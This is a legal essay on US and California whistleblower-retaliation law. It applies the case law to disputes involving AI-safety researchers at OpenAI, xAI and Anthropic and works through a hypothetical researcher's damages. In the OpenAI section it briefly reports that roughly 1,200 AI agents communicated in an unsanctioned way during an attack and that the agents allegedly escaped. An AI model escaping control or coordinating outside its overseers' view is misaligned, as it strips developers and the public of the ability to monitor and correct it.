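When an employee has no direct evidence of her employer's motive, courts often use a procedure from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The employee first presents enough evidence to suggest retaliation. The employer then gives a lawful reason for its action, but doesn't have to prove that the reason is true. The employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext, meaning a false explanation that hides the real one.

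Sarbanes-Oxley and the nuclear, aviation and trucking statutes are more generous to employees. The employee only has to show that her complaint was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer then loses unless it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the complaint. California's model jury instructions explain this standard as "highly probable", whereas most civil claims need only be more likely true than not.

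| Law | What the employee must prove | What the employer must then prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) and Title VII | The employer would not have acted without the complaint | Nothing, though it must give a reason |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | The complaint played some part | It would clearly have done the same anyway |
| Section 1102.5 and SB 53 | The complaint played some part | It would clearly have done the same anyway |
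| California public-policy claim | The complaint was a substantial motivating reason | It would probably have done the same anyway, if it relies on that defence |

### Lawson and the shifting burden

For years, many courts in California used the *McDonnell Douglas* procedure in cases under Labor Code section 1102.5, although section 1102.6 sets out the contributing-factor test. Wallen Lawson's case ended this practice.

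Lawson sold PPG's paint in Lowe's stores in southern California. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint in colours that customers did not want, so that Lowe's would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to PPG's ethics hotline and told his supervisor he would not do it. PPG investigated and ended the practice, but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson. Lawson was also missing his sales targets. PPG put him on a performance plan and later fired him.

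A federal judge rejected Lawson's claim against PPG because he had not shown that his missed sales targets were a pretext for firing him. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), Justice Kruger held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that Lawson did not have to show pretext, because section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code applied. He only had to show that his complaints had contributed to his dismissal, even if his sales had too. PPG would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him over his sales alone.

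Employers can meet this standard. Later in 2022, a California appeals court ruled for Sacramento County, which had removed Cynthia Vatalaro from her post for insubordination and dishonesty. The court concluded that the county would have removed her even if she had not complained. Wells Fargo also won under the similar Sarbanes-Oxley test against the banker who had reported unauthorised accounts.

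### Murray and the employer's intent

Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank UBS about securities backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make the reports more favourable to their business. The supervisor sympathised but told him not to alienate the desk. Soon after Murray complained again, the supervisor recommended that UBS remove him from the team, despite having just given him a very good review. UBS dismissed Murray in February 2012 and said it was cutting jobs.

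In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), Justice Sotomayor wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must prove that his complaint contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer felt any hostility towards him. A jury had awarded Murray about $900,000. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had overturned the verdict because the trial judge did not tell the jury that Murray had to prove UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court rejected that requirement.

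One of her examples was an employer that transfers a whistleblower because it thinks he might be happier in a job without SEC reporting duties. The researcher's manager gave a similar reason for transferring the researcher. If Sarbanes-Oxley protected her complaint, proving that he meant well would not be a defence. He would have a defence if he thought she would be happier elsewhere for a reason unconnected with the complaint, such as her repeated requests to do more theoretical work.

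In February 2025, two of the three judges on a Second Circuit panel threw out Murray's verdict and ordered a new trial, thirteen years after UBS had dismissed him. The trial judge had told jurors to ask whether Murray's complaint "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision. The two appeals judges held that "tended to" was a mistake because it let the jury rule against UBS over a complaint that might influence such a decision but had not influenced this one.

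The dissenting judge had a good point, since other courts and the Labor Department had long used nearly the same words to define a contributing factor. The difference between "affected" and "tended to affect" is real, but few jurors would probably have noticed it.

### The same facts under two tests

Suppose the researcher reports the altered test result on 2 March. Three days later, the company's security team finds that she recently emailed an internal presentation to her personal account, against company rules. Her manager moves her off the project on 10 March and cites the email as his reason. He also writes to a colleague, "First that complaint, now this. I've had enough." Two other researchers broke the same rule last year. The company moved one to another project and warned the other.

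The judge concludes that the complaint and the presentation both influenced the manager. She thinks there is a 60% chance that he would have moved the researcher because of the presentation alone.

The researcher loses under a but-for test, because she would probably have lost the project anyway, but she wins under section 1102.6. The message shows that her complaint played a part in the transfer, so the company has to prove that the same transfer was highly probable without the complaint, and a 60% probability does not meet that standard.

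Judges don't normally put numbers on these questions, but if "highly probable" means something like 75%, the choice of test decides every case in which the judge's estimate is between 50% and 75%. Many disputes probably fall in that range, because managers who are annoyed with an employee tend to have several reasons.

The researcher would lose under either test if the company had moved everyone who broke the rule, including people who had never complained. She could also lose under either one if the manager had not sent the message and she had no other evidence that the complaint mattered to him.

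### California's 90-day presumption

An employee with little evidence except the timing may get some help from California law. Since January 2024, section 98.6 of the Labor Code has included a presumption in favour of an employee's claim if the employer takes a prohibited action within 90 days of her protected activity. The researcher complained on 2 March, so the period would run until 31 May and include the transfer and the remark about being happier elsewhere. A smaller equity grant in June would fall outside it.

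The presumption doesn't make an unprotected complaint protected, so it would not help someone who warned about a lawful launch and could not identify any law that covered her warning. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that it acted for another reason, and the statute does not specify how much evidence that takes.

The presumption appears in section 98.6, not section 1102.5. Section 98.6 covers conduct protected by the chapter that contains section 1102.5, so an employee who reports a violation can probably use the presumption by suing under both sections. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter, so a covered employee who warns of a catastrophe without reporting a violation may not be able to use the presumption, although SB 53 gives her the contributing-factor test.

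Federal courts have no such rule and can be strict about timing. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court approvingly cited decisions holding that a gap of three or four months was too long to prove causation by itself. It also held that an employer already considering a transfer before a complaint may go ahead with it afterwards. A manager who can produce a February email proposing the researcher's transfer is therefore in a much better position than one who first thought of it on 9 March.

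### The confidentiality defence

An AI developer that dismisses an employee who raised a safety concern may well say that she broke its confidentiality rules. Safety staff handle some of a developer's most sensitive material, and they often know people at other developers and outside research groups. Over two or three years, many of them will have sent a file to the wrong account or said slightly too much in conversation.

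The employer's explanation can therefore be true but incomplete. Under the contributing-factor test, the employer has to show that it would have punished an employee who committed the same breach of its rules without complaining. If it usually responds to a misdirected file with a reminder but dismissed the researcher for misdirecting one, she has a strong answer.

How the company found the breach also matters. If it began searching her messages the day after she complained and found a breach from two years earlier, she could argue that her complaint contributed to her dismissal by prompting the search. That argument fails if a routine scan flagged the breach before she complained.

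A company may also discover a breach only after it has dismissed someone. Christine McKennon, a secretary at a Nashville newspaper company, lost her job at 62 and sued for age discrimination. During the case she admitted that she had copied confidential financial documents to protect herself. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the company could not justify her dismissal with something it had not known at the time. But if it could prove that it would have dismissed her for the copying, she generally could not get her job back, and her compensation for lost pay would stop at the date it found out.

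Under that limit, if an AI researcher proves retaliation but the company finds unauthorised copies a month after dismissing her, she might recover one month's pay and nothing for the shares that would have vested over the next three years.

### Copying documents to support a complaint

Employees copy documents because they fear that nobody will believe them or that the evidence will disappear. Courts understand this, but they limit what a whistleblower may take.

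In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Co.* (1996), an employee who had been refused a promotion searched his supervisor's desk, copied confidential personnel documents and showed them to a colleague. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, held that age-discrimination law did not protect this conduct, and said it did not want to encourage employees to go through their employers' files.

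In *Kempcke v. Monsanto* (1998), by contrast, an employee found documents on his company-issued computer. He thought they showed a plan to push out older staff and gave them to his lawyer. The Eighth Circuit let him pursue his claim, partly because he had come across the documents innocently.

Many cases fall somewhere between these two, and courts weigh the details. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), the Sixth Circuit listed six considerations:

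- how the employee got the documents
- whom she gave them to
- what they contained
- why she gave them to that person
- what the employer's confidentiality policy said
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking the policy

Niswander had given her lawyers customers' insurance files that had little to do with her claim, and she lost. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), Joyce Quinlan, a personnel manager, had copied more than 1,800 pages for a sex-discrimination case. New Jersey's supreme court held that her employer could dismiss her for taking a document but not because her lawyer had used it to question a witness.

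Courts are more sympathetic to employees who report to the government. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a bank in San Diego, took confidential files when he reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators, and the bank sued him. In 2017, a federal judge refused to throw out his argument that public policy in favour of whistleblowing excused him, because she wanted to know more about what he had taken and why before deciding.

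The researcher is safer copying as little as possible. Two pages that show the original and altered test results would support her complaint, and a court would probably excuse her for giving them to the Attorney General. But it might object if she downloaded the whole evaluation folder and the folder included users' conversations and working instructions for making a toxin. If she can identify the file by name and date so that investigators can demand it from the company, she may not need to copy anything.

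### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

Two recent disputes show how hard it can be to tell whether an employer acted because of an employee's conduct or in retaliation. Both concern alleged dismissals, so neither will test constructive discharge.

OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after the Hugging Face attack. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026. It reported that OpenAI had accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said that day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

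The three published their joint letter a week later and gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- **Korbak** says the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He says he never shared any, and he calls the reason pretextual.
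- **Wang** says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, using a permission left over from recruiting work.

OpenAI said on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and added that OpenAI strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

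A company is somewhat less likely to retaliate against employees for views it shares. But it can agree that outside evaluation is valuable and still resent the employee who keeps asking for more of it.

#### METR's role

OpenAI had given METR unusual access. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes what he and METR's staff found when they examined the attack, including that about 1,200 agents had communicated in an unsanctioned way. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. He and two METR employees spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's text, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

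Korbak was METR's technical contact, so his job required him to discuss sensitive matters with outsiders. Whether he did anything wrong therefore depends on what OpenAI had authorised him to share, not on a general rule against sharing information. METR presumably has copies of what he sent, but it told NPR that it would not comment on the dismissals.

His own account creates a difficulty. Section 1102.5 probably does not protect what he told METR, so if OpenAI fired him over those conversations, its reason may have been lawful, however harsh. His claim would be stronger if he could show that OpenAI used METR as an excuse and fired him for something he had told his managers. Balesni faces the same problem. The timing could help them both, because any protected report they made to managers about the July attack would fall within 90 days of their dismissal.

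Wang's case is more like the disputes over copied documents. If an old permission was still active and she never used it again, dismissal seems extreme. If she opened the executive's messages after she stopped needing them, a judge might compare her to O'Day. Her public explanation covers why she still had access, but not which messages OpenAI accuses her of opening.

#### What OpenAI has not disclosed

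OpenAI has not said publicly what information each person mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke or who decided to dismiss them. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. Employers often keep such details private, partly out of fairness to the people they dismissed, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence of retaliation. Its statements have been vague but fairly consistent, which makes it hard to accuse the company of changing its story.

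Those statements conflict with Korbak's account. If OpenAI told him that METR was the only reason for firing him, and later gave a court a different reason, he could use the difference as evidence of pretext. Because he says OpenAI put nothing in writing, he would have to persuade a judge or jury that he remembers the conversation correctly.

In 2024, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The dismissals could help the company show that it treats leaks strictly. But Aschenbrenner later said he had angered managers by warning the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that this was why it fired him, but the dispute makes him a poor example of an employee who leaked without complaining. A more useful comparison would be a salesperson or engineer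 who told a supplier too much and had never raised a safety concern.

None of the three appears to have filed a retaliation claim by early December 2026. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

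The state is suing on its own behalf, so it cannot win the three their jobs back. But if any of them warned a manager about those signs, the state's allegations would support the argument that they reasonably believed OpenAI was breaking the law.

The following evidence would help a court decide why OpenAI fired them:

| Evidence | Would suggest retaliation | Would suggest a genuine conduct decision |
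|---|---|---|
| Korbak's messages to METR | He sent only what OpenAI had authorised | He sent material that managers had told him to withhold |
| Documents Balesni shared | He had removed the secrets, as the letter says | They still contained trade secrets |
| Logs of the executive's inbox | Wang opened nothing after her recruiting work ended | She opened unrelated messages |
| Start of the investigation | It followed a complaint to managers | It followed a routine security alert |
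| Other employees' breaches | OpenAI gave them warnings | OpenAI fired them too |
| Decision-makers' messages | They discuss the three employees' criticism | They discuss only the breaches |

The answers could differ for each person. OpenAI might have had a good reason to dismiss one and used the same investigation as a pretext to dismiss another.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim went further than the three former OpenAI employees by suing his employer. He filed in a California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, according to Claims Journal. Kim was one of xAI's early hires in 2024, and the company promoted him to a senior position within months. He says his attempts to put safeguards on Grok made him a target. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* adds that he claims to have raised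 concerns about discriminatory bias as well as safety.

He is seeking unspecified damages for retaliation and wrongful discharge. xAI and SpaceX do not appear to have made a defence public, and no court seems to have ruled on his claims as of early December 2026.

Kim says his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, fired him just before his safety presentation. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate because it believes that an employee "may disclose" a violation, so it could protect Kim even though he had not yet given the presentation. If his slides described how Grok had broken a law and Ba fired him to stop others from seeing them, section 1102.5 would fit his case well. If the slides only recommended more safety testing, he would have to rely on his earlier complaints. SB 53 cannot help him because it took effect after his dismissal.

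xAI could argue that a company whose founder wanted safety testing, as Kim says Elon Musk did, had no reason to punish someone for demanding it. Kim could reply that Ba had a personal reason, since the presentation might have revealed to Musk that Ba was disregarding his instructions. If Ba made the decision, xAI could not escape liability just because Musk would have disagreed with it.

If the retaliation claim rests on section 1102.5, as it probably does, Kim need only prove that a protected complaint contributed to his dismissal. For wrongful discharge, he must prove that it was a substantial motivating reason. So if Ba mainly wanted an engineer who would release products faster but was also tired of a protected complaint about discrimination, Kim might win the retaliation claim and lose the wrongful discharge claim. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, could also argue that it never employed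 Kim.

xAI may say that Kim performed poorly, clashed with Ba or lost his job in a reorganisation. Several kinds of evidence would help a jury choose between these explanations and his:

- messages showing when Ba decided to dismiss him, and whether Ba knew about the presentation by then
- drafts of the slides, and any earlier emails in which Kim connected a problem with Grok to a law
- his performance reviews after his promotion, especially any criticism that came before his complaints
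- the treatment of other senior engineers who disagreed with Ba about something other than safety
- what Ba told Musk and other leaders about the reason, and whether xAI still gives the same one

The first item may matter most. If Ba had decided in July to replace Kim, and nobody scheduled the presentation until September, the timing would be a coincidence. If Ba received the slides and fired Kim the next day, xAI would need very good evidence that it was going to dismiss him anyway.

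## Protest resignations, safety duties and the limits of remedies

Devin Kim and the three former OpenAI employees say their employers got rid of them, but in the two best-known departures over AI safety in 2026, both men chose to leave.

### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

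Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of mistreating him. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

Neither company immediately responded to questions, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told CBS it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN he mostly agreed with Coxon. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published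 an essay calling for slower development across the industry. Coxon called the essay "a substantial step" towards what he wanted, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026).

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error: it releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that they get bigger as the models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety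 and security practices.

Robinson objected to the culture, but he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

Neither man appears to have alleged retaliation. On their own accounts, they have no claim for constructive discharge, because they objected to what the companies were doing to the world rather than to how they were treated themselves. Andrea Brown, by contrast, could point to specific things Lockheed did to her after she complained, including taking away her job, her office and her staff. Coxon gave up his unvested shares by choice, as the broker who left Citigroup did, and it makes no legal difference that his chief executive largely agreed with him.

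Earlier departures were similar. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon with Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That is closer to the pressure in the older cases, but he did not describe it as punishment, and a company can underfund a team simply because it has other priorities.

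An employee can have both kinds of reason for leaving. The researcher might lose her project after complaining and also think the company is reckless. If she announces her resignation by posting only that she cannot take part in a race to superintelligence, the company will show the post to the jury as evidence that she left on principle.

### Whether ignored warnings can make a job intolerable

This distinction can seem unfair. Suppose the researcher warns for six months that a model could help someone make a nerve agent. Her manager thanks her each time, changes nothing, and then asks her to help prepare the launch. She might find that much harder to bear than working in a storeroom, and some reasonable people in her position would resign.

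She would still have two problems in court. Judges look at working conditions when they decide whether a job was intolerable, and hers are much the same as before. The company could also point to colleagues who share her fears and have stayed. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic "is trying its best". His example makes it harder to argue that a reasonable person who believed the warnings would have had to leave. It doesn't prove that everyone could reasonably stay, since he may think he can do more good inside the company.

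She would also have to show that the company acted because she complained. Ignoring a warning is not the same as punishing someone for giving it. If the company would have launched the model even without her objection, the launch cannot be retaliation.

Mining law gives more protection to people who quit over danger, but a miner who leaves because the roof may fall is protecting his own life and is covered by a mine safety statute. An AI researcher who resigns in protest is mostly worried about harm to strangers, and no similar statute lets her refuse to work on a dangerous model.

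A New Jersey case from the drug industry is uncomfortably close to hers. Grace Pierce, a doctor, led research at Ortho Pharmaceutical on a liquid diarrhoea medicine intended for infants, among others. The formula contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. Her team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, but the others later gave way to management. Pierce refused to continue, citing the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project and criticised her performance. Her salary would have stayed the same, but she saw the change as a demotion and resigned.

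In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), New Jersey's supreme court recognised a claim for dismissals that violate public policy, but held that Pierce did not have one. Scientists disagreed about saccharin's safety, and Ortho could not test the drug on people until the Food and Drug Administration allowed it. The court thought there would be "chaos" if doctors could each follow their own conscience in deciding whether a research project continued. On that reasoning, Pierce would have had no claim even if Ortho had treated her far worse.

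New Jersey has since passed a broad whistleblower statute, and *Pierce* does not bind courts in California. The court's worry about individual conscience was reasonable, but it doesn't justify punishing the person who objects. Ortho could have continued the research without harming Pierce's career. The court also relied on a regulator to check the drug before anyone took it, and AI researchers often have no such regulator.

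Ignored warnings can help prove an employee's claim if the company does more than ignore them. If her manager orders her to put a false test result in a report to a state agency, she can argue that he is forcing her to choose between her job and breaking the law. If he stops answering all her emails after she complains, including those about her ordinary work, a jury could treat his silence as part of a campaign against her rather than just a rejection of her advice.

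### Reporting risks as part of the job

Unlike Brown, a director of communications, Robinson was paid to write about the risks of new models. When an employee is paid to find problems, her employer can argue that reporting them is just her job and therefore not protected activity. If courts accepted this argument everywhere, a safety evaluator could lose protection for nearly everything important she says at work.

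In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, had written a memo arguing that a sheriff's deputy made false statements to get a search warrant. He said his superiors then reassigned him, transferred him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. The decision could affect someone who tests models for a government agency, but it does not determine what a private AI company may do, because the First Amendment does not restrict private employers.

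Some courts have applied a similar rule, often called the manager rule, to private employers. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's Inc.* (1996), a personnel director warned her company that it might be breaking wage law and lost her job about two weeks later. The Tenth Circuit held that the Fair Labor Standards Act did not protect her, because she was advising the company on how to obey the law and had never gone beyond that role to oppose the company.

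Other courts have refused to extend the rule to Title VII, including the Fourth Circuit in *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015) and the Eleventh Circuit in *Patterson v. Georgia Pacific* (2022). Title VII protects employees who oppose discrimination and has no exception for those whose job is to oppose it.

The safety statutes mostly protect the evaluator, but in nuclear power Congress had to settle whether the law covered internal reports. In 1984 the Ninth Circuit held that it protected a quality inspector who reported problems within his company, reasoning that nuclear regulation works only if inspectors are free to find fault. The Fifth Circuit held the same year that another inspector's internal report was not protected. Congress amended the statute in 1992 to cover complaints to an employer.

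| Law | Reports made as part of the employee's job |
|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | Protected, according to OSHA |
| Nuclear statute | Protected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Protected, according to the Administrative Review Board in a 2010 case about an auditor at Morgan Stanley |
| Section 1102.5 | Protected by the wording of the statute since 2014 |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly protected |
| Title VII | Protected in most courts that have considered the question |
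| False Claims Act | Protected, but some courts require a clearer warning to the employer |
| Fair Labor Standards Act | Not protected in several courts unless the employee steps outside her role |
| First Amendment, for government staff | Not protected |

The job-duties argument is hard to make under SB 53 because the law covers only employees who are responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. If the law did not protect what they report in the course of that work, it would protect hardly anyone.

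Joel Lippman, whose job was the medical equivalent of a safety evaluator's, won in New Jersey. He was a doctor and senior executive at Ethicon, which, like Ortho, belonged to Johnson & Johnson. He sat on committees that assessed the company's products, and he repeatedly argued that some were unsafe and should be recalled or kept off the market. Ethicon fired him in 2006, citing an inappropriate relationship with a subordinate. In *Lippman v. Ethicon* (2015), the state's supreme court held that the whistleblower statute protects "watchdog" employees on the same terms as other employees. The court found no basis in the statute for a lower court's requirement that they first exhaust every internal means of objecting.

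The job-duties argument has some merit. An evaluator might write fifty critical reports a year, and a company should be able to dismiss her if forty of them are wrong. But protection doesn't prevent that, because she would still have to prove that the company acted because of a protected report and not because her work was poor. Accepting the argument would also leave the people most likely to discover a serious problem with the least protection.

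Even where the law protects evaluators, their jobs can make retaliation harder to prove. A manager who receives a critical report every week may not realise that one of them is a complaint about a violation. In *Reed v. KeyPoint Government Solutions* (2019), the Tenth Circuit rejected a quality control analyst's retaliation claim under the False Claims Act partly for this reason. Her job was to find and report problems, and she had not shown that the company knew she was doing anything more.

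Timing is also weaker evidence of retaliation when the employee reports risks constantly. Dismissing an engineer a week after his only complaint looks suspicious, but an evaluator who files a report every Friday will have filed one within the past week whenever she is dismissed.

She can reduce both problems by sending a separate message when a finding is more than routine. She might write, "This is not a normal test report. We are about to launch without a test that our published framework requires, and I believe that violates SB 53." She should send it to her manager or someone else the law lists, even if page 30 of her evaluation already reports the same fact.

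### What a court can order

If the researcher wins, the main remedies under most whistleblower statutes are meant to put her in the position she would have been in if her employer had obeyed the law.

Back pay covers the wages and benefits the employee lost between the unlawful act and the judgment, minus what she earned elsewhere. Reinstatement gives her the job back. If that is unrealistic, perhaps because the two sides can no longer work together or the job no longer exists, a court may award front pay for her future losses. An injunction is an order to do something, such as remove a false review from her file, or to stop doing something.

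Judges generally prefer reinstatement to front pay because front pay requires them to guess how long the employee would have stayed. Reinstatement also keeps an experienced safety employee in the company, which is useful to everyone else. But a researcher who has spent three years accusing her manager of retaliation may not want to work for him again.

In 2016 a federal judge in New York awarded about $2.7 million in front pay to Julio Perez, a chemist at the drug company Progenics, after a jury found that the company had violated Sarbanes-Oxley by firing him. The award covered the years until he was likely to retire. A young AI researcher with several job offers would find it much harder to get an award covering so many years.

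None of these remedies necessarily changes a model launch. The researcher's claim is about how the company treated her, so an order that restores her job, pay and shares gives her everything she lost. A judge who has heard evidence about a job transfer is also poorly placed to decide whether a model is safe.

Delay makes this worse. Brown gave notice in early 2008, and the Tenth Circuit ruled for her in 2013. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in five years, so the model the researcher objected to could already have been withdrawn by the time she returned.

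Sarbanes-Oxley tries to speed up relief. If OSHA finds for an employee, it can order the company to take her back while the company contests the finding. These orders can be hard to enforce. In 2006 the Second Circuit overturned an injunction that would have made a company obey one.

SB 53's temporary orders may work faster, but they would only put the researcher back on the project. She could repeat her objection, and the company could overrule her again. Reinstatement might affect the launch if her old job included the power to block it and the company had not since changed its approval process.

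An employee who wants to stop a launch would do better to give her evidence to an authority that can act on the danger itself. California is seeking an injunction against OpenAI in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and a former employee could not easily seek one through a retaliation claim. Her case might help indirectly, because the company may have to hand over documents that interest a regulator, and the prospect of damages may make managers more careful next time.

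### The researcher's financial loss

The money at stake depends heavily on her shares. Suppose she has a $2,000,000 share grant that vests evenly over 48 months, and the company forces her out after 18 months, so she loses $1,250,000 of it. She goes four months without her $300,000 salary, then finds a job with the same salary and a new $1,000,000 grant over four years.

The fairest comparison covers the 30 months left on her original grant. She spends 26 of them in the new job, so about $542,000 of her new grant vests in that time, assuming it also vests evenly.

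| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shares lost | 30 months at $41,667 | $1,250,000 |
| Salary lost | 4 months at $25,000 | $100,000 |
| New shares | 26 months at $20,833 | −$541,667 |
| **Net loss** | | **$808,333** |

Her net loss is about $808,000 before any change in the value of either company's shares, and nearly all of it is equity. A court that counted only wages would award her $100,000.

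If the court agrees that the company forced her out, the missed salary is the easiest part to prove, although the company could argue that she should have found work sooner. The shares are harder, because she would have received them only if she had stayed. If the court rules two years after she left, $683,333 of her loss is in the past and $125,000 is still to come. The judge can check whether the company has since closed her old team or dismissed most of its members, but has to predict what would have happened in the remaining six months.

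The company might also argue that she would have left soon anyway, since AI researchers often change jobs. If the judge agreed that she would have stayed only 12 more months, her loss would fall to about $433,000. The company could use evidence such as an email telling a friend that she planned to quit in the spring, which could reduce her award by several hundred thousand dollars.

Share prices can change the result even more. If her old company's shares double in value and her new company's stay the same, her loss rises to about $2.06 million. If her old company's shares halve instead, her loss falls to about $183,000. A judge can look up the price of a listed company's shares, but a private company's shares may have no reliable price, and the two sides will probably disagree about which date to use. The judge could avoid some of these problems by ordering her old company to hand over shares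 instead of cash, as the administrative law judge did for Timothy Dietz before he lost on appeal. The judge would still need to account for the grant from her new employer.

Her new shares are uncertain too. If she joins a start-up, they may turn out to be worthless, and she will lose any unvested shares if she leaves or the start-up dismisses her. If the judge refuses to speculate about the shares she would have earned at her old company, it would be unfair to deduct the full value of shares she has not yet earned at the new one.

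A court is most likely to reject claims for things the company never promised her, such as a promotion or another grant next year. She would have a better argument if everyone on her team with similar reviews received a new grant every January. Without evidence like that, a judge may well decide that nobody can know what she would have received.

If she also qualified for double back pay under Dodd-Frank, the missed $100,000 would become $200,000. It is less clear whether a court would double the value of her lost shares, because the statute doesn't define back pay.

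### Refusing to work for a rival

A wronged employee must also make reasonable efforts to limit her losses. This could be awkward for someone who shares Coxon's view that the leading companies are all behaving recklessly, because the jobs most like her old one are at those companies.

California's leading case on this is *Parker v. Twentieth Century-Fox Film Corp.* (1970), brought by the actress Shirley MacLaine under her married name. The studio had agreed to pay her $750,000 to star in a musical, then cancelled it and offered her the same fee for a western in Australia. The state's supreme court held that she could refuse the western and still recover her pay, because the role was "different and inferior".

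A safety job at a rival AI developer is neither of those things, even if the researcher thinks it would be wrong to take it. Suppose she turns one down and joins a charity that pays her $120,000 a year and grants no shares. She then loses $1.74 million over the 30 months. If her old employer can prove that she could have had the job at the rival, with the same salary and a $1,000,000 grant, the court may award her only $808,000, and she would not recover the other $932,000.
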